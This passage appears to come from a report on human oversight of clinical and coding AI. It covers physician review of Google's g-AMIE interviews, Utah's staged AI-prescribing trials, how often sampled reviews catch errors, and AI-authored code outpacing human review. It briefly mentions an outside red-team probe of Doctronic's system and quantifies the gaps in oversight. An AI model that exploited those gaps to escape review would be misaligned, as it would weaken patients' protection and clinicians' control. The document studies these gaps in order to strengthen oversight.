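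When the simulated clinician expressed doubt, the three models tested this way recovered the accuracy they had lost. The simplest precaution is for the clinician to write down an opinion but keep it from the program until the program has answered. The two opinions are then independent, so agreement between them is some evidence that they are right. The program in the Chanda study did not see the physicians' answers, so this precaution addresses copying by the program but not deference by the physician.

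**Monitoring overrides.** A hospital can count how often each clinician rejects the software's advice, as an insurance regulator could do with medical directors, but the count can mislead. Singh and colleagues describe a hypothetical nurse practitioner who rejects a recommended heart drug because he has never started a patient on it, although he agrees with the evidence. Another clinician accepts 95% of recommendations without evaluating them. Counting rejections would make her look like the better user of the software, even though she provides no check on it. The hospital would learn much more from what each of them did when the software was wrong, and it can find some of those cases afterwards from test results and later diagnoses.

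None of these remedies reliably prevents a clinician from accepting wrong advice, so it matters what the clinician does after noticing a disagreement. Rereading the program's argument is a risky way to choose between the two opinions, because the argument will probably be fluent even if it is wrong. Examining the patient again, asking another question or ordering a test is better, because it could reveal a fact that settles the matter. A clinician at the bedside can usually do this in minutes, but a physician who reviews an AI's interview after the patient has gone cannot.

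## An experiment in which physicians reviewed an AI's patient interviews

In July 2025, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues at Google described an arrangement in which an AI interviews a patient and a physician later uses the record of the interview to decide what to do. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* reports their test of it on simulated patients. In this asynchronous review, the physician, who never meets the patient, checks the case after the interview but before the patient receives any advice.

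The AI system, g-AMIE, is a restricted version of a Google research system called the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer. A case goes through four steps:

1. The AI interviews the patient by text. It takes a general history, asks questions to test the diagnoses it is considering, then summarises what it has heard and asks the patient to correct it.
2. A second program checks each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain individual advice, meaning a diagnosis or recommendation tailored to that patient.
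3. A third program writes a medical note and a draft message to the patient. The note covers what the patient reported, any measurements, the likely diagnoses and a plan.
4. The physician sees the transcript, the note and the message on one screen, edits the note and message if necessary, and either sends the message or asks the patient for another consultation.

One simulated patient, a 47-year-old called Amy Zhang, had burning stomach pain and had vomited twice. She mentioned that her vomit looked like coffee grounds, which can mean bleeding in the stomach, only after the AI had summarised her case and asked what it had missed. She asked whether it could be cancer. The AI replied that it could not discuss specific possibilities and that a doctor would review her case. Its draft listed a peptic ulcer first and recommended an acid-reducing drug and an urgent endoscopy (a camera examination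 of the stomach). The physician added a warning to go to hospital if the vomiting returned, and sent the message.

### Comparison with supervising a nurse practitioner

The researchers modelled the arrangement on how physicians oversee nurse practitioners and physician assistants, which varies widely. Some American nurse practitioners work independently within a defined scope. Others have a written agreement with a physician, who may audit their prescriptions or charts, and a third group works under closer direction. Vedadi and colleagues place g-AMIE closest to the written agreement. Some workplaces also require a physician to co-sign certain prescriptions, tests or referrals, and g-AMIE extends that requirement to every diagnosis and recommendation.

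The AI is therefore allowed to do much less than many nurse practitioners. Sherry Simon, the nurse practitioner in *Warren v. Dinter*, could diagnose and treat Susan Warren on her own authority. But a nurse practitioner can usually examine the patient, and a supervisor can ask her how ill the patient looked, while g-AMIE's only information is what the patient typed. A supervisor who works with the same nurse practitioner for months also learns which cases she handles well. The physicians in this experiment did not know who or what had conducted each interview.

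### The experiment

An outside laboratory wrote 60 scenarios with known answers. British guidance expects physician assistants to handle only half of the conditions independently. Actors played each patient once with the AI, once with a primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The 20 physicians had only a few years of independent practice, while the ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants had somewhat more experience. Both control groups had to interview by text, withhold individual advice, and write the same kind of note and message as the AI.

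Twenty more experienced primary care physicians then reviewed the cases, with instructions to act as if they were responsible for the outcome. A separate panel of 19 physicians rated the interviews, the notes before and after editing, and the reviewers' decisions. The actors, reviewers and raters did not know which interviews the AI had conducted, although its notes were noticeably longer.

| Share of the 60 cases | AI | Physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
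| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interviewer withheld individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |
| Raters judged the whole process poor or very poor | 20.0% | 35.0% | 25.0% |

The AI did well at diagnosis. To check whether each diagnosis matched the correct answer, the researchers used a program built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same model that g-AMIE used. The program might have favoured answers phrased like its own, but the independent physicians also rated the AI's diagnoses above those of both control groups.

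Physicians spent about 40% less time reviewing an AI case than physicians in an earlier Google study spent on a full text consultation. The saving over an ordinary appointment could be smaller, since doctors usually talk faster than they type. Reviewers spent slightly longer on the AI's cases than on the clinicians', probably because the AI's notes were long, and those interviewed found the editing mentally demanding.

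### What the reviewers' edits added

The reviewers' edits improved the AI's diagnoses in 4 of 60 cases (6.7%), worsened them in 13 (21.7%) and left 43 unchanged. On this measure, the diagnoses would have been better overall without the edits.

But many of their edits were meant to shorten the notes, add advice about when to seek urgent care, or correct statements that the transcript did not support. The warning they gave Amy Zhang could have saved her life without changing her diagnosis. Edits also tended to improve the AI's follow-up recommendations, although they made its recommended tests worse.

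The raters judged the reviewer's final decision appropriate in only half of the AI's cases. In 43.3%, they thought the reviewer had either changed a message that should have gone out as it was or failed to make a change it needed. In the remaining 6.7%, or four cases, they thought the reviewer should have asked for another consultation because there was not enough information. The raters approved of even fewer decisions in the control groups' cases.

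### Good drafts or missed errors

The simplest explanation for these results is that the AI's drafts left little to improve. It ranked the correct diagnosis first in 49 cases and left it off the list in only five. The same reviewers improved 12 of the control physicians' diagnoses and 10 of the other group's, so they could evidently find mistakes when there were more of them. The researchers also mention regression towards the mean. If a rating depends partly on luck, an unusually good draft will tend to score lower the second time and a poor one higher, even if the edits make no real difference.

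This probably explains much of the result for diagnoses, but it doesn't explain why the raters disapproved of half of the decisions or rated 12 AI cases poor or very poor overall. On their scale, "poor" meant that the reviewer had left a clinically significant error uncorrected or made the wrong decision, and "fair" meant that the reviewer had caught such an error. The raters appear to have rated about seven AI cases fair, which suggests that the reviewers missed more serious errors than they caught. The raters can't have applied the scale strictly, though, because they seem to have rated about two-thirds of the cases good or excellent. Both ratings required a correct decision, and the raters thought only half of the decisions were correct.

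Some of what the reviewers missed was probably not in the record. The AI asked about 64% of the warning signs on the scenario writers' lists, which was more than either control group, and the researchers point out that a good clinician would not ask about every one. But it is much easier for a reviewer to correct a sentence that contradicts the transcript than to notice a question the AI didn't ask.

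Amy Zhang's case shows how this can happen. The clinician from the nurse practitioner and physician assistant group asked her directly about blood in her stool or vomit and learned that she had also passed black, tarry stools, another sign of bleeding. The clinician also asked for her vital signs and got her temperature, blood pressure, pulse and oxygen level. The AI had asked about her bowel movements only at the end of a question about food, and its summary mentioned neither black stools nor vital signs. Her physician already had a strong clue in the coffee-ground vomit, so the omissions may not have affected the diagnosis. They mattered more for deciding whether she could safely wait at home, because a fast pulse or low blood pressure can mean that a patient has lost a lot of blood.

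The reviewers also had few ways to fill such a gap, since they could only ask for another text consultation if they doubted a case. In later interviews they said they wanted to call patients themselves, arrange tests or send an ambulance. The raters found several cases in each group in which the patient needed a video or in-person assessment but the plan did not provide one. In the earlier formula, reading the transcript more carefully does not lower s, the share of serious cases that only an examination would catch.

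The two explanations therefore seem to apply to different parts of the job. The reviewers had little to add to the AI's list of diagnoses, but they were not good enough at recognising when a patient needed something other than a message. A service that used this arrangement should at least let the physician telephone the patient and make booking an examination as easy as approving the draft. The physician who approves the message is deciding the patient's care, whereas Fulbright, in *Reynolds*, was giving a colleague informal advice. That physician would find it hard to defend letting a bleeding patient wait by saying that the software offered only two options.

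Researchers could measure how many errors reviewers catch by putting known mistakes into some of the drafts, as in the automation-bias experiments on mammograms. They should also tell the reviewers that an AI wrote the drafts. A physician who knows this and has found the last hundred drafts acceptable may read the next one less carefully than the reviewers in this study did.

### Limits of the simulation

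The patients were actors who answered from a script. They could report a temperature or blood pressure if the interviewer asked, but nobody could listen to their lungs or press on their abdomens. The 60 scenarios covered a wide range of conditions but did not match the mix of patients in a real clinic. The reviewers had no training in this kind of review, and some edited the notes with billing or other clinicians in mind, edits the raters may not have valued. All the researchers worked for Google's parent company, which paid for the study.

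The comparison between the AI and clinicians is the weakest part of the study. Stutz and Harris (2025) warn in the company's summary, *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*, that the workflow would "likely significantly underestimate clinicians' capabilities". The researchers had designed it for an AI, and the clinicians had no training in it. Physicians in particular learn to connect their questions to a diagnosis as they go, and are used to telling patients what they think. One control physician told a pregnant patient about plans to order blood tests to adjust her epilepsy drug, which broke the experiment's rules but would be normal in a clinic. The results are more useful for comparing the AI's drafts before and after review than for deciding whether the AI is better than a doctor.

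### A later study with real patients

Google has since tested a less restricted version of the system on real patients at a primary care clinic in Boston. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports that 100 adults completed a text interview with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment. This version told patients about possible diagnoses to discuss at the appointment. A physician watched each chat live and could stop it. Patients then saw a different clinician from the clinic, not necessarily their usual one, in person or by telehealth.

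The study therefore did not test asynchronous review, but it does show what live supervision can add. The supervising physicians never had to stop a chat for safety reasons. They stepped in with comments three times, to ask about symptoms that could have meant an emergency, to explain when to seek emergency care, and to correct the AI's mistake about the date of an operation. A physician reading the transcript the next day could have corrected the date but would have had to contact the patient to ask about the symptoms.

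None of the 100 chats had a safety stop, which is encouraging, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Clinic staff had screened out emergencies, so the study could not show whether the AI would recognise a patient who needed an ambulance. The study also excluded pregnant patients and people seeking mental health care.

Eight weeks later, the researchers compared the AI's suggestions with the final diagnoses of the 98 patients who had kept their appointments. The AI had included the final diagnosis in its list for 90% of them and ranked it first for 56%. The second figure is well below the 81.7% in the simulation, although the two studies used different patients, versions of the system and scoring methods. In 52 of the 98 cases, no diagnostic test had confirmed the diagnosis, and the clinician could have read the AI's list before making it. Some of the agreement may therefore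 reflect the AI's influence on the clinician.

Independent physicians found no significant difference between the AI and the clinicians in the quality of their diagnoses or the safety of their plans. The physicians rated the clinicians' plans more practical and better value for money. The clinicians had an advantage because they could examine the patient and read the medical record in addition to the AI's interview.

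In 16 of 60 completed surveys, clinicians reported that they had not had a chance to read the AI's transcript or summary before the appointment, partly because of delays in emailing transcripts to them. Missing this reading was unlikely to do much harm in Boston, because the clinician was about to see the patient. In asynchronous review, the record is all the physician has, so approving the draft without reading the record would be nominal sign-off. Software that requires the physician to open the transcript can't ensure that the physician thinks about it.

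Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announced a much larger study with the company Included Health, and Google has since launched it. Researchers could measure what a reviewer adds in real care without sending patients any unreviewed advice. They would need to keep both the AI's original draft and the physician's edited version, then compare each with what the patient turned out to have.

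## Utah's trials of prescribing by AI

In Google's experiment with simulated patients, a physician read every case before the patient received any advice. Two trials in Utah start with the same safeguard and then reduce it. In one, a program from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for long-term conditions. In the other, an app from Nolla Health assesses acne and prescribes treatment. Physicians at first check each prescription before the pharmacy receives it, later check each one afterwards, and eventually check only a sample.

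Utah normally allows only licensed people to prescribe. In 2024 the legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can join a licensing agency in suspending enforcement of such a rule for one company for up to 12 months, with possible extensions. The office uses these trials to learn whether the rule should change.

### Renewals by Doctronic's program

The terms of the renewal trial are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. The state announced the trial in January 2026. A renewal goes through four steps:

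1. The patient proves their identity and photographs a pill bottle or an old prescription label. The program matches the name and reads the drug and dose.
2. The program checks Surescripts, a network with records of patients' prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it escalates the case to a clinician licensed in Utah.
3. The program asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and any blood tests the patient should have had.
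4. It either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a physician.

Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that an AI produced the renewal and can refer it to a Doctronic physician. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician in person or by telehealth.

The program is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled drug. The original list of permitted drugs had 192 entries, including vitamins, allergy tablets, blood thinners and sildenafil, the drug in Viagra. For sildenafil, the program has an advantage over the questionnaire Richard Holmes used, because the prescription record may show that a patient also takes nitrates. But the program does not receive the patient's medical record, so it has information about blood pressure or kidney function only if the patient mentions it.

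### First prescriptions for acne

Nolla's trial began on 5 October 2026. Patients upload photographs of their face from five angles and fill in a medical history. The app scores the acne and chooses a treatment from a list. The list has eight creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). The app can write first prescriptions as well as renewals.

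The app may not prescribe any oral drug, including isotretinoin, an acne treatment that can cause severe birth defects. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it must also block or escalate patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or have severe acne. The office calls such rules hard stops.

Diagnosing a new condition is a bigger responsibility than renewing a drug that a doctor has already chosen. But acne creams are much safer than blood thinners, so a mistake will usually do less harm (L in the earlier formula). The wrong cream may only redden the skin, though the app could do more damage by mistaking another condition for acne and delaying the right diagnosis.

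### How the checks shrink

| Stage | Doctronic | Nolla |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before release | A physician reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients (later changed to 250 prescriptions in each medication group) | Two physicians review every prescription for the first 100 patients |
| After release | Physicians review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients | Physicians review every prescription weekly for the next 400 patients |
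| Sampling | Physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month | Physicians review at least 10% of prescriptions each month |

Published accounts differ on some of these numbers. HealthDay mentions one physician in Nolla's first stage, but the state and Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a law firm's summary of the agreement, both give two, which is probably right. HealthDay and Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* both give 400 patients for the second stage, but Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, said about 500 in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. He may have included the first 100.

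The Doctronic agreement requires physicians to check prescriptions for 250 patients in total. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported in January that physicians would check 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which is stricter than the signed agreement. The state later adopted a similar rule, as the office explains in its FAQ.

Nolla can reduce its checks only if the app agrees with its reviewers at least 95% of the time and misses no hard stops. Doctronic's agreement lists the rate of agreement with physicians as a measure but sets no minimum. In both trials, the state must approve each move to lighter review.

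Doctronic was still in its first phase in May 2026, and its initial 12 months ended in October. According to the office's FAQ, the office decides whether the trial continues, with no automatic renewal, and phase two still needs the office's approval.

### The first Doctronic results

The state released results after five months, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The program recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed in 91% of those. It escalated the other 28%, and physicians thought 69% of these escalations were justified. For every 100 requests, that works out roughly as:

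| | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Program recommended renewal | 66 | 6 |
| Program escalated the case | 19 | 9 |

The nine unnecessary escalations took some of the physician's time and made patients wait. The six disputed renewals are more worrying because the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before agreeing. If this pattern continues after the program can send renewals directly to pharmacies, about one in 11 will go out without information that a physician would have asked for.

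Some of the missing test results might have been normal, so these six are not necessarily errors. Agreement in the other 66 does not prove that those renewals were safe, because the physicians judged them using what the program had collected and could have missed the same unreported problem. The physicians also worked for or with Doctronic, which needs good results to reduce its checks.

The sample was probably small too, because the trial was still in a phase originally meant for 250 patients. If the figures came from 250 requests, 180 of them would have been recommended renewals, and the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 86% to 94%. Even the top of that range is below the 95% that Nolla must reach, though the two companies may measure agreement differently.

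Before the trial, Doctronic told the state that its system matched clinicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. The company's two founders helped write that study, which did not test renewals. The 91% figure is lower but more useful because it comes from the job the program is now doing.

### Checks from outside the company

About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said on its progress page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had analysed the cases where its program and physicians disagreed and rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk".

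An outside team had also tried to make the system misbehave and found potential weaknesses. The office replied that the safeguards greatly limited the danger to typical users. That assurance is weaker for men who order Viagra online after their own doctors have refused it, since they are not typical users.

Later trials have more outside scrutiny. A physician chosen by the state's Medical Licensing Board oversees Nolla's prescription reviews, according to HealthDay. In October 2026 Utah also announced a network of independent evaluators, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. An evaluator who sees only the program's own transcripts will miss the same problems as the company's physicians, so these evaluators will also need the medical records of some patients.

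### The Medical Licensing Board's call for suspension

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic trial immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the service was running. Its members wrote that every renewal requires a clinical reassessment to adjust the dose and look for side effects, new drug interactions or signs that the drug no longer works. They warned that without this reassessment, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

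The state refused the Board's request to shut down the program the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal. They also complained that 11 of the Board's 14 members had signed the letter outside a public meeting, and reminded the Board that its role was advisory. In Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*, Doctronic said that physicians would remain involved throughout.

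Physician approval was a good reason not to stop the first phase, since a suspension would have protected few patients and ended data collection. But it does not justify the phases in which physicians review prescriptions later or not at all, which were the Board's main concern. The officials relied on the program's questions, its escalation rules and the earlier phases to make the later ones safe, and the trial is supposed to test whether they will.

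The Board also overstated its case, since doctors can often reasonably renew a prescription for blood pressure tablets without reassessing a stable patient. It is harder to say how the program would determine that a patient is stable.

The Board now has more influence. It has set up a working group that meets regularly with the office, and Nolla met with the Board before its trial was approved.

### Whether the program should see the full record

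The office took up the question of missing information in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of 6 May. A prescription record shows what a pharmacy dispensed. A full health record can also show a falling kidney function, a new diagnosis, a pregnancy, a bad reaction after one dose, or a hospital's decision to stop the drug. The office set out three options:

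- **Option A:** Doctronic may renew a prescription only if it can retrieve the patient's health record from another provider, or if the patient agrees to a free telehealth appointment on the first or second visit to the platform.
- **Option B:** Doctronic must recommend retrieving the record or booking the appointment, but a patient may decline both and give a reason.
- **Option C:** The trial continues unchanged.

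The office recommended Option B, arguing mainly that ordinary renewals often rely on no more information. Doctors in emergency departments and on telehealth platforms frequently prescribe without a patient's full record. In busy primary care practices, a covering clinician may work through a queue of requests with little individual review. Utah pharmacists can supply an emergency refill of 30 days or the quantity last dispensed without the prescriber's approval.

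This is an argument from custom, so Judge Hand's answer in *The T. J. Hooper* applies. If clinicians renew prescriptions too casually, an AI that copies them will do the same, and can do it on a much larger scale. Moreover, a pharmacist's emergency refill is meant to cover the gap until the patient can reach a prescriber, not to replace the prescriber for a 90-day renewal.

The office conceded that its comparison was "not a complete defense of the Doctronic model". An emergency doctor can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may remember them, but the program can do neither. The trial covers chronic disease, where the office also accepted that missing information matters most, since the right dose depends on how kidney function, blood pressure or mood has changed over time.

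The office still thought Option A would add little safety, because the permitted list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. That is hard to accept, because elsewhere in the memorandum the office names kidney tests as relevant to metformin, a listed diabetes drug, and proposes compulsory blood tests for several other listed drugs. In the five-month results, the program also escalated some cases because they needed new laboratory work.

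The office had a better argument about access. It cited an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and so may have no record to retrieve. But they could take the free appointment instead, so Option A would exclude only those who refused or could not attend, and nobody yet knows how many that would be. The office also cited an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed, but easier renewals would not help those who forget their tablets or stop because of side effects.

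### Drugs removed or restricted

The office did propose stricter rules for some drugs, partly in response to public comments from members of the medical and pharmacy boards:

| Drug | Proposed restriction |
| --- | --- |
| Flecainide and similar heart-rhythm drugs | Remove from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which reduce clotting | Ask about bleeding, neurological symptoms, interacting drugs and planned procedures before each refill, and escalate if any answer is yes. Require current laboratory results, a physician visit at about day 90 and a review twice a year. |
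| Prednisone and methylprednisolone, which are steroids | No automated renewal of short courses. For long-term prednisone, a physician visit at day 60 and every three months after that. |
| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic | A blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at day 90 |

The state has since removed flecainide, along with butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache tablets.

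These rules apply a version of Option A to the drugs that need it most. Deciding drug by drug makes more sense than choosing one of the three options for the whole list, because the values in p × s × L > C vary by drug. A missing kidney test could lead to a serious bleed in someone taking apixaban but hardly matters for someone renewing an ordinary allergy tablet. By the same reasoning, the office could extend the laboratory requirement to metformin.

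### Who answers for an unread renewal

Every prescription in the trials carries a licensed physician's name, even if no physician has read it. The Doctronic agreement protects that physician from state discipline for relying on the program, as long as the physician does not deal directly with the patient or another clinician. In effect, the state lets physicians sign off in name only. According to the office's FAQ, a physician approves such renewals through the protocol that physicians set for the system. This is close to Cigna's argument that its doctors made the medical decision when they wrote the list of codes.

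The agreement does not change malpractice law, so an injured patient can still sue. In its terms of service, however, Doctronic had stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and that its services created no doctor-patient relationship. It had also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Doctronic charges $4 a renewal, so under those terms a patient harmed by the wrong drug could have recovered very little. Becker's reported that the company had meanwhile taken out malpractice insurance for the AI.

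The office rejected these terms in its memorandum. It proposed deleting the malpractice waiver without replacement, and exempting the renewals from the damages cap and from the term denying a doctor-patient relationship. As the earlier telephone cases show, many American courts will not find a duty without such a relationship, so the denial could have given Doctronic a defence even if a court refused to enforce the waiver.

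The office now says that participating companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must carry malpractice insurance or self-insure. Michelle Mello of Stanford, quoted by TechTarget, thought the Doctronic contract was unclear about the company's accountability for injuries.

### The FDA's position

Utah can suspend only its own rules, so the FDA still regulates medical devices, and these programs may well be devices. Doctronic can argue that its program qualifies for the decision-support exemption while a physician approves every renewal, but the argument is much weaker when the program sends renewals straight to a pharmacy. Nolla's app also analyses photographs to grade a disease, which probably rules out the exemption at every stage.

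The FDA has so far not intervened in the trials. In January 2026 it took no position on Doctronic and said the matter was outside its purview, according to Becker's, citing Politico. A later Associated Press report, summarised in Russian in The Insider's *В штате США Юта ИИ будет выписывать рецепты без надзора человека*, adds that the FDA had authorised no AI chatbot but intended to show restraint. A former FDA chief counsel told Politico that the agency might defer to the state or eventually require authorisation, so neither company can treat the FDA's restraint as approval.

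### What each stage can detect

Suppose physicians review n cases and find no serious error. If the true error rate is r, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest error rate that remains plausible, known as the 95% upper bound:

| Cases with no serious error | Highest plausible error rate | Errors at that rate in 10,000 prescriptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
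| 100 (Nolla, first stage) | 3.0% | about 300 |
| 250 (Doctronic, original first phase) | 1.2% | about 120 |
| 500 (Nolla, first two stages) | 0.6% | about 60 |
| 1,250 (Doctronic, original first two phases) | 0.24% | about 24 |

The table counts one prescription per patient. A perfect first stage would therefore be encouraging, but it could not show that serious errors are rare enough for a service with many thousands of patients.

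The bounds also hold only if reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only half, the plausible error rates roughly double, so finding no serious errors in 250 cases would be compatible with a rate of about 2.4%. The experiments on automation bias give good reason to worry that reviewers will miss errors. Nolla's two reviewers should catch more than one would, but only if each judges the case without seeing the other's answer.

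Doctronic's original rule covered 250 patients across 192 drugs, so physicians might have reviewed only a handful of people taking a particular blood thinner. Requiring 250 prescriptions in each medication group is an improvement. If the groups match the nine classes on the permitted list, the first phase would cover at least 2,250 prescriptions. Physicians could still review very few prescriptions for rare drugs, since aspirin is in the same class as apixaban and could account for most of that class's 250.

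Review after release can detect the same errors as review before release, but it can't stop the pharmacy from supplying the drug. Nolla's weekly review would often be soon enough for a cream that irritates the skin. But a patient who needed to stop a blood thinner before surgery might bleed before anyone read the case.

Sampling detects much less. If physicians review a random share q of prescriptions, the chance that the sample includes at least one of k faulty ones is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ:

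| Faulty prescriptions that month | Chance with a 5% sample | Chance with a 10% sample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 5 | 23% | 41% |
| 10 | 40% | 65% |
| 30 | 79% | 96% |

If five prescriptions are faulty, a 10% sample has a 41% chance of including at least one of them. If the physician notices only half of the faults in the sample, the chance of detection drops to 23%. If the program makes the same mistake five times a month for six months, there will be 30 faulty prescriptions, and a 10% sample will very probably include at least one. Sampling can therefore reveal a repeated fault, but usually after several patients have received the wrong prescription.

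The state could get more from the same number of reviews by checking every blood thinner prescription and very few for allergy tablets. It could also require full review again after a software update, because the earlier results came from a different version of the program. Mello warned that companies may make significant changes after approval without comparable scrutiny. After a severe adverse event, Nolla must already report it within 24 hours and return to full physician review.

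Even a physician who read every transcript would miss some errors. A patient who does not know that she is pregnant or that her kidneys are failing will give answers that look consistent. Doctronic has to report harm only when it becomes aware of it, which may never happen if the patient goes to a hospital unconnected with the company. To find such cases, the state would have to follow a random group of patients and compare their prescriptions with their later blood tests, diagnoses and hospital visits.

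## Comparing clinical supervision with the oversight of AI agents

Utah lets physicians check fewer prescriptions as each program builds up a record, much as a hospital gives a trainee more independence over time. Companies face a similar choice about how much to check the work of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a database, often with nobody watching. Some health researchers want AI to be supervised as hospitals supervise clinicians, or licensed as states license them. Software development is a good place to test the comparison because programmers reviewed each other's work long before AI wrote any of it, and they keep detailed records.

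### A company that doubled its code

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

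By the end, the average active developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. AI probably didn't cause the whole increase. The main estimate is that it multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. By then, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-authored work.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
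| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 a year later, while the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times. The number of pull requests with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, so people were doing more real reviewing. But the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

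Reviewers approved roughly half of all pull requests without comment, both before and after. It is impossible to tell from the records which reviewers checked the changes carefully and found nothing wrong, and which may have approved them without really checking.

The researchers call the merge rate essentially flat, although it fell by six points. It is weak evidence about the quality of review, because a reviewer who approves everything unread produces a very high merge rate. Reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier change, are slightly better evidence. If careless review had let through a lot of plainly broken code, reverts should have risen sharply. Their share of pull requests fell slightly, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

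The revert rate is not evidence that reviewers were catching what they used to catch. Developers don't revert a change if nobody has noticed its fault, such as a security hole that no attacker has found yet. They also repair many faults with a new change instead of undoing the old one. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times with AI use, faster than pull requests overall, but the researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. Developers were especially likely to open a bug fix in the week after merging AI-labelled code, but they were almost equally likely to open a new feature, so they may simply have been busier.

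### Errors that escape review

The number of errors that get past a reviewer is

N × e × (1 − c)

where N is the number of items, e is the share that contain an error, and c is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches. Suppose a team reviews 1,000 changes a month, 5% contain a serious error and reviewers catch 60% of them. Volume then doubles, but the team has no more hours for reviewing.

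| | N | e | c | Errors that escape |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 1,000 | 5% | 60% | 20 |
| Volume doubles and reviewers stay as careful | 2,000 | 5% | 60% | 40 |
| Volume doubles and reviewers spend half as long on each change | 2,000 | 5% | 40% | 60 |

Doubling the volume has tripled the number of escaped errors. To get back to 20, the reviewers would have to catch 80% of errors with half the time per change, or the AI would have to make mistakes in only 1.7% of changes.

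The revert rate would barely show this. If one escaped error in ten leads to a revert, reverts go from 2 in 1,000 changes to 6 in 2,000, or from 0.2% to 0.3%. A manager looking at a monthly chart could easily call that flat.

The team could instead read half of the changes as carefully as before and approve the rest unread. If it picks them at random, it catches 30 of the 100 errors, which is worse than skimming everything. If it can pick the half that contains 80 of the errors, it catches 48. So a team short of time does better to concentrate on the risky changes, provided it can tell which they are.

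Clinicians have the same shortage of time. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarises an argument by Price that "rushed" health care leaves clinicians little time for the careful oversight regulators expect.

The software company knew N but apparently not e or c. It could estimate c by planting known errors, as researchers did with the mammograms. Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, used this method to test ChatGPT as a checker of chemistry results. When asked neutrally to evaluate the results, ChatGPT noticed three of five planted faults. It found the other two only after being told that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong. It also raised speculative concerns about a correct set of results.

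Five faults are far too few to give a reliable rate, but the pilot suggests that a reviewer who has been warned of an error will look better than one doing routine work. A company should therefore plant errors without announcing them. The test should also include sound work, since a reviewer who objects to everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

### Proposals to treat AI like a clinician

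Because reviewers have limited time, medical training relaxes supervision in steps. Students first watch, then work under direct supervision, then under indirect supervision, and finally alone. *Generative Language Models in Medical Education* argues for applying the same steps to AI, because competence depends on the setting. A student trusted to take a history in one situation may need close supervision in another, and a model that passes examinations may still fail when it has to apply local rules or make sense of a patient's confusing story.

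*Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Gin, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar proposal for AI used in medical education, such as software that screens applications to medical schools. EPAs, or entrustable professional activities, are the specific tasks that a supervisor decides a trainee may do. According to the Center for Engaged Learning, the proposal is to judge AI by its ability, integrity and benevolence, as supervisors judge trainees. Ability is the easiest of these to apply to software.

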